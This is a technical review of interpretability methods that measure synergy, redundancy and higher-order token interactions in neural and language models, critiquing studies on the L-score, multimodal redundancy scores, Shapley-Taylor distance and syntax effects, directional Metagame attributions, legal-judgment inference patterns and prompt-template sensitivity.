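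Enouen and Liu compare ordinary neural networks with additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input and can also include terms for small groups of inputs. For hourly demand for shared bikes, adding these group terms reduced the normalised squared error from 17.4% to 6.23%, slightly below the neural network's 6.59%. Enouen and Liu attribute much of this improvement to synergy between the hour and whether it is a working day. For predicting which tree species covers a plot of land, group terms raised accuracy from 72.4% to 82.2%, compared with 80.4% for the neural network. Altitude and soil type are correlated in this data, and Enouen and Liu identify their interaction as redundancy.

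These improvements show that interactions matter in both datasets, but either synergy or redundancy could produce the same improvement. The evidence for which one is present comes from a plot of the pair's joint effect and, for the trees, the correlation between altitude and soil. Small groups were also not enough for photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy was 33.2% with single image patches, 46.8% with three-by-three blocks, and 65.0% with the unrestricted network. Enouen and Liu did not test language models.

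### The L-score

In *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) place synergy and redundancy on a single scale based on prediction error. They add features to a model in random order and record how much each one reduces the mean squared error. For each pair of features, they plot the two reductions against each other, with one cloud of points for each order of addition. If the features are redundant, only the one added earlier reduces the error much, whereas if they are synergistic, most of the reduction comes with the later one.

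The L-score summarises the two clouds:

L = s₁ · s₂ · (h₁ − h₂)/2

Here s is close to 1 for a long, thin cloud, and h ranges from −1 for a vertical cloud to 1 for a horizontal one. The score is −1 for perfect synergy, 0 for independence and +1 for perfect redundancy. These signs are the opposite of those for an AND or OR pair that raises the output.

Shamail and McWhite tested the score on synthetic data with unrelated features added as distractors. In one dataset, the target was X₁³X₂ plus noise. The L-score was strongly negative, indicating synergy, and SHAP interaction values, which are based on Shapley values, also detected it. In the other dataset, the target was X₁ and the second feature was X₁³ plus noise. The L-score was strongly positive, indicating redundancy, but the SHAP interaction values did not detect it. Correlation and mutual information between the features detected the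 redundancy but not the synergy.

The SHAP result may be correct. A model can predict X₁ from X₁ alone or from a sum of separate terms for the two features, and neither model contains an interaction. The redundancy comes from the correlation in the data, as with the additive function of two copies. Conversely, the L-score cannot distinguish AND from OR when the bits are fair and independent. If the model makes the best possible prediction from the bits it has, both functions show the synergistic pattern, with the first bit reducing the squared error by 0.0625 and the second by 0.125.

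In another test, the target was the product of three features, and every pair had an L-score of about −0.7. Shamail and McWhite consider it an advantage that pairwise scores can reveal a three-way interaction, but three separate pairwise synergies could also make every score negative. Their three-dimensional plot is better evidence of a three-way interaction because it shows that the error falls substantially only when the third feature is added. All these tests used synthetic data with known relationships, so they don't show how the score performs on text, where many words are correlated and interact at once.

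### A separate redundancy score for text and images

In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) measured synergy and redundancy within individual predictions. Their model combines features from two sources, such as the words of a film's plot and patches of its poster. Training encourages separate components of the model, called experts, to specialise in unique, synergistic or redundant evidence. For pairs with one feature from each source, they scored an expert's output for the correct class, ablating features by setting them to zero.

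They measured synergy with the Shapley interaction index, estimated from four random contexts per pair. Since a negative index can also come from features that work against each other, they introduced a second score for redundancy. In each context, let g(u), g(v) and g(uv) be the gains from restoring one feature, the other, or both, and let m be the larger of g(u) and g(v). The score uses two quantities:

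- support: the smaller of g(uv) and m, or zero if that is negative
- deviation: the absolute difference between g(uv) and m

The redundancy-gap score is the average support divided by 1 plus the average deviation. In a single context, it gives the following values for idealised pairs:

| Pair | g(u) | g(v) | g(uv) | Redundancy gap | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
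| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| They cancel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Only u matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score separates redundancy from cancellation, but it also gives the maximum value to a pair in which v has no effect, because m depends only on the stronger feature. Capping the support at the weaker feature's gain would reduce that pair's score to zero.

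To test whether the scores identify pairs that matter, Kim and colleagues took the most important 10% of features from each source and formed all the cross-source pairs. They then masked 5% of these pairs, choosing either the highest-scoring ones or random ones. The tasks were classifying films by genre, classifying app screens by type (from a screenshot and a wireframe), and detecting hate speech in tweets with images. The film results are F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrong labels, and the others are accuracies.

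| Task | Nothing masked | Synergy expert, random pairs | Synergy expert, top pairs | Redundancy expert, random pairs | Redundancy expert, top pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film genres | 0.6789 | 0.5703 | 0.5600 | 0.6136 | 0.5932 |
| App screens | 0.5479 | 0.5137 | 0.4795 | 0.5240 | 0.5171 |
| Hate speech | 0.7004 | 0.6796 | 0.6798 | 0.6839 | 0.6745 |

Kim and colleagues report that masking the top pairs did more damage than masking random pairs on all three datasets. The table supports this in five of the six comparisons, but for synergy in the hate speech task, the top pairs did marginally less damage. Several other differences are also small, and each dataset's results come from a single trained model, so it is unclear how many would recur.

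The test also cannot confirm that a pair is synergistic or redundant, because it measures only the joint drop. Masking each feature of the selected pairs separately would help, and would also identify pairs in which only one feature matters.

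## What pairwise measurements have found in language models

Researchers have measured token interactions in models ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The results closest to the pair score come from Singhvi and colleagues (2025), who tested whether tokens interact more when they are close together, linked by grammar or part of the same idiom. They cut English Wikipedia text to 20 tokens and used random sampling to estimate Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT. Their scores are unsigned, so the results can't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

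### Distance between tokens

The scores fell steadily with the distance between the two tokens and with the pair's distance from the predicted token. This decline, the most consistent of the findings, appeared in both models and in the 2024 preprint, which used 50-token inputs.

Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, in which each word contributes separately and grammar doesn't matter. A smaller interaction between distant tokens isn't enough to show this, because distant words usually affect the next token less. If a nearby pair has single drops of 1 each and an interaction of 0.5, and a distant pair has single drops of 0.1 each and an interaction of 0.05, the distant pair's interaction is a tenth of the size but just as large relative to its single drops. The interaction should be compared with the single drops before distant context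 is called additive.

GPT-2's scores were roughly twice as high as BERT's. In the preprint, Singhvi and colleagues take a similar difference as a sign that BERT combines tokens more additively. But the two models have different prediction tasks. BERT can use the words on both sides of the one it predicts, so its predictions may be more confident, which would lower its scores by increasing the norm they are divided by.

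### Syntax, and why the two versions disagree

Syntactic distance is the number of grammatical links between two words in a dependency parse, a diagram that connects each word to the one it depends on. In "The dog that barked ran", the words "dog" and "ran" are three positions apart but only one link apart. Singhvi and colleagues grouped word pairs by how many positions apart they were and, within each group, calculated the rank correlation between syntactic distance and interaction. A negative correlation means grammatically close words interact more.

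The summaries of the two versions contradict each other. The preprint's introduction claims a strong link in masked models such as BERT but not in autoregressive ones such as GPT-2, while the 2025 paper claims the reverse. The detailed results disagree less:

| Version | Input length | GPT-2 | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 preprint | 50 tokens | Significant correlations all negative | Significant correlations all negative, and stronger than in GPT-2 |
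| 2025 paper | 20 tokens | Significant correlations all negative, from −0.05 to −0.09 | Five negative and five positive, from −0.09 to +0.04 |

GPT-2's result therefore kept its sign, while BERT's result changed. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, an abstract that is apparently the earliest version of the study, also reported the link to syntax in masked models.

Singhvi and colleagues don't explain the change. The clearest difference in method is input length, which affects both which pairs are available and what contexts they appear in. A random context for a 50-token text contains many more ablated tokens than one for a 20-token text, and BERT may handle these poorly. The fill could also have changed, since the preprint specifies the padding token but the later paper doesn't specify a fill for text. Running both lengths with the same fill would show whether either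 difference is responsible.

The 2025 correlations are all weak. A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Correlations this small reach statistical significance only in large samples (about 9,600 pairs for a correlation of 0.02). Pairs from the same sentence also aren't independent, so the usual significance test overstates the evidence. The results support a slight tendency in GPT-2 but are inconclusive for BERT.

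The treatment of split words may also affect the correlations. Singhvi and colleagues assigned a syntactic distance of zero to tokens that overlap in the parse, including pieces of the same word. In the preprint's appendix, they tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model, and found that pieces of one word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens in German, Turkish and English. If BERT behaves the same way, these pairs have the smallest syntactic distance and unusually low scores, which would push the correlation upwards.

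They suggest that pieces of a word interact little because the model can predict a missing piece from the rest. This explanation holds only if the prediction runs in one direction. If the model can recover an ending from its stem but not the stem from its ending, ablating the ending changes nothing, whether or not the stem is present, and the interaction is zero. If the model can recover each piece from the other, the pair is strongly redundant, like "Hong" and "Kong" when ablation uses replacements that fit the context, and an unsigned score should be high.

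### Idioms and other fixed phrases

Singhvi and colleagues found fixed phrases with an automatic tagger that distinguishes idiomatic expressions such as "close call" from common but literal ones such as "near miss". In the 2025 paper, pairs inside either kind of phrase interacted more than the average pair at the same distances, in both models. Idiomatic phrases scored higher than literal ones.

The literal phrases are a useful control because their words also tend to occur together. Frequent co-occurrence alone should therefore raise interaction equally in idioms and literal phrases. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the extra interaction in idioms comes from meaning. This is plausible, but the comparison controls only for distance, and the two kinds of phrase may also differ in predictability or parts of speech.

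All three versions of the study report the extra interaction in fixed phrases, but they differ on where it is clearest. The earliest abstract reports a stronger effect in autoregressive models. In the preprint, BERT showed it at all distances, while GPT-2 showed it mainly when the tokens were far from each other and from the prediction. In the 2025 paper, both models showed it throughout, most clearly for nearby predictions. The evidence that fixed phrases have extra interaction is therefore stronger than the evidence for any contrast between the two kinds of model.

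Singhvi and colleagues applied the same method to Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, using about 20 minutes of recordings and replacing the removed slices of sound with silence. Neighbouring slices interacted more at a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. Phoneticians would expect this, because the sound of a vowel depends heavily on the consonants around it.

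### Which token influences which

A pair score is symmetric, so it can't show whether "not" changes the role of "good" or the reverse. Baniecki and colleagues try to recover a direction with a method they call the Metagame, which works as follows:

1. Choose a method that gives every token an importance score.
2. Keep token i in place, mask different sets of the other tokens, and recalculate i's importance each time.
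3. Treat the other tokens as players in a game whose payoff is i's importance. The Shapley value of token j in this game is j's influence on i.

Token i's own effect is its importance when all the other tokens are masked. This effect and the other tokens' influences add up to i's original importance.

The function f(x, y) = x + xy² shows how the split depends on the first step. With x = 3, y = 2 and zero as the fill, the four outputs are 15, 0, 3 and 0, and the pair score is 12. Their formulas give these influences:

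| Importance method | Influence of y on x | Influence of x on y | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 12 | 24 | 36 |

Baniecki and colleagues prove that, if the importance scores are Shapley values, the two influences add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair. Their proof also shows that the two influences are equal, so ablation alone gives the interaction no direction. Any asymmetry comes from a method that uses the model's internals, and different methods can split the same interaction differently.

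One study applied AttnLRP, which passes an output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, to the open model Gemma 3. It averaged the results over up to 100 tokens of the model's response. In a prompt about radiology, "embolism" increased the importance of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" reduced the importance of "embolism". A single symmetric score for the pair would combine these opposite influences and could hide both.

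They also measured recall, the share of pairs marked by people that the method detected. Each prompt had two to four marked pairs, including negations and words that change each other's connotations. The researchers report that adding interactions to AttnLRP captured more of these relationships, but they describe the analysis as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts and call for tests of faithfulness.

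High recall would show that the method agrees with human readers, which isn't the same as showing what Gemma 3 computes. Recall also ignores false detections. Since nearby tokens interact more in general, a good control would be a rule that simply selects neighbouring tokens. One of the pairs the method highlighted was "class" and "ify", the two pieces of a single word. (That differs from the low scores for word pieces in XLM-RoBERTa, but one example from another model and method doesn't overturn them.)

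In a test on CLIP with a more objective answer, Baniecki and colleagues combined four labelled images into a grid and measured how much of the interaction linked each object's name to the correct image. Random scoring would give 0.25. With all four names in the text, an importance method called Grad-ECLIP also scored 0.25, and its Metagame version scored 0.84. This is good evidence that Metagame can find real interactions between words and images, but not that it finds those between words in Gemma 3.

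### Legal judgments

Other researchers use AND and OR terms to assess whether a model reaches the right answer for the right reasons. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) applies them to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them specialised in law. The researchers took 100 cases per task from English and Chinese collections, and legal experts chose ten phrases in each case. The researchers replaced ablated phrases with learned baseline embeddings and scored the output by summing the log-odds of the tokens in the judgment.

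Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases included the actions of someone other than the defendant. An AND term counted as reliable if it contained a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For an OR term, the reliable share was the fraction of its phrases that were relevant. By this measure, unreliable terms made up more than half of the interactions' total size, although the models' judgments appeared correct.

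In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, one of the legal models, correctly predicted "Assault" for Andy. The word "bit" contributed +0.33 to the score, but "with a shovel" (+0.93) and "death" (−1.04) had larger effects, although both describe Bob's crime. Only 41.5% of the total counted as reliable.

SaulLM's 41.5% could be close to chance or far above it, depending on the mix of terms. Four of the ten phrases in this case were relevant, two were irrelevant and four were forbidden. If all single-phrase terms had the same size, 40% of the total would count as reliable. OR terms spread evenly over all groups would also give 40%, but AND terms spread the same way would give only about 6%, because most large groups contain a forbidden phrase.

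The labels also depend on the assumption that forbidden phrases should have no effect in any masked version of the case. But the AND term for "death" mostly reflects texts in which the other key phrases are missing. If the words about Bob's attack are masked, a reader might reasonably suspect that Andy caused the death and consider "Assault" less likely. The term may therefore reflect a sensible response to missing information rather than confusion about the full case.

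The study also found that more than about 60% of the interaction effects cancelled out, and interpreted this as ambiguity in the models' judgments. But cancellation can arise without ambiguity. Suppose an output is 1 when at least two of three cues are present and 0 otherwise. Its AND terms are +1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. Their absolute values add to 5 but their sum is 1, so 80% cancels, even though every cue supports the same answer.

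Direct changes to the text are more convincing. In a robbery case, replacing the victim's occupation, "a judge", with "a volunteer" changed SaulLM's prediction from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". "A programmer" also changed it, while "a lawyer" and "a policeman" did not. With "a volunteer", one AND term containing the occupation fell from 0.22 to 0.06, which may help locate the cause. But the changed predictions are evidence that the occupation matters even without any interaction terms.

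### Small changes to the prompt

If AND and OR terms describe how a model reasons about a question, they should remain after a trivial change in formatting. Qin and colleagues tested this on their 50 open models with multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU, two standard benchmarks. They used five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The output score was the log-odds of the correct answer, and they replaced words with mask tokens in the question and options but not in the template.

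When changing the template changed the model's answer, about half of the large terms reversed sign. Most of the others at least doubled or halved, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed similar. Most large terms were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

Random signs would produce a reversal rate of one half. Qin and colleagues treat the instability as a hidden weakness of the models, but it may also mean that many of the terms aren't meaningful units of the models' reasoning. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be partly true.

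They also gave each model a sensitivity score. For each term that was large under at least one of two templates, they divided the change between templates by the average of the two absolute values, then averaged the results. In their example, the term for "lay" and "eggs" changed from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which gives about 0.03. The term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which gives 2, the maximum. Any change of sign gives 2, so the score is the same whether a term ends just past zero or reverses at full strength.

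The scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger models tended to be more stable, as did models fine-tuned on instructions and prompts that included worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their components, were less stable than ordinary ones. Changing the threshold for what counted as a large term barely affected the ranking of models, and the main patterns also appeared on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased prompts.

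Terms for large groups of words were the least stable, and the improvements appeared mainly in terms for small groups. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. Suppose a new template shifts each output by a small, independent amount with standard deviation σ. A term for m words combines 2ᵐ outputs, so its standard deviation is 2σ for a pair but 32σ for ten words. Terms for large groups would therefore be unstable even if the model handled complex patterns as reliably as simple ones.

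For the same reason, a pair's full-input score may be much steadier than these results suggest. The score is the sum of many unstable AND terms, but most of their errors cancel because it depends on only four model outputs. Measuring it under five templates would take 20 runs per pair.

### Whether the model uses these patterns

AND and OR terms can always reproduce any function of the masks, even a table of random numbers, so their matching a model's output on every masked input gives no evidence about how the model works. Qin and colleagues nevertheless argue from this match that the terms are the inference patterns that make up the model's internal logic. The legal study claims only that the match partially guarantees this interpretation, but the same objection applies.

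Sparsity is better evidence because the outputs could have required many terms. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the largest 3% or 5% of the terms reproduced the outputs with little error, so a short formula describes the model's behaviour on masked texts. But different mechanisms that produce the same outputs, such as a backup component and a capped sum, would have identical terms.

Researchers can also test an interaction method on models whose rules they already know. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) check interaction methods against known grammars in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. This is a more reliable way to catch a method that finds the wrong interactions than checking its agreement with human labels on ordinary text.

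### Findings that depend on signs

Reversing the sign of every interaction would leave some of these findings unchanged and contradict others.

| Finding | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Interactions weaken with distance | Magnitude |
| Grammatically close words interact slightly more in GPT-2 | Magnitude |
| Words in idioms interact more | Magnitude |
| "Embolism" and "pulmonary" influence each other in opposite ways | Sign, and the choice of importance method |
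| More than half of the interactions in legal judgments are unreliable | Magnitude |
| Most effects in legal judgments cancel out | Whether signs differ within a case |
| Half of the large terms reverse when a new template changes the answer | Whether signs differ between templates |
| Larger models are less sensitive to the template | Both |

Even the findings that use the sign of the interaction score don't identify synergy or redundancy, because none of these studies adjusts the sign for whether the pair together raises or lowers the model's output. This adjustment would have required no extra runs in the legal study, since the 1,024 masked versions of each case already provided the four outputs needed for every pair of phrases.
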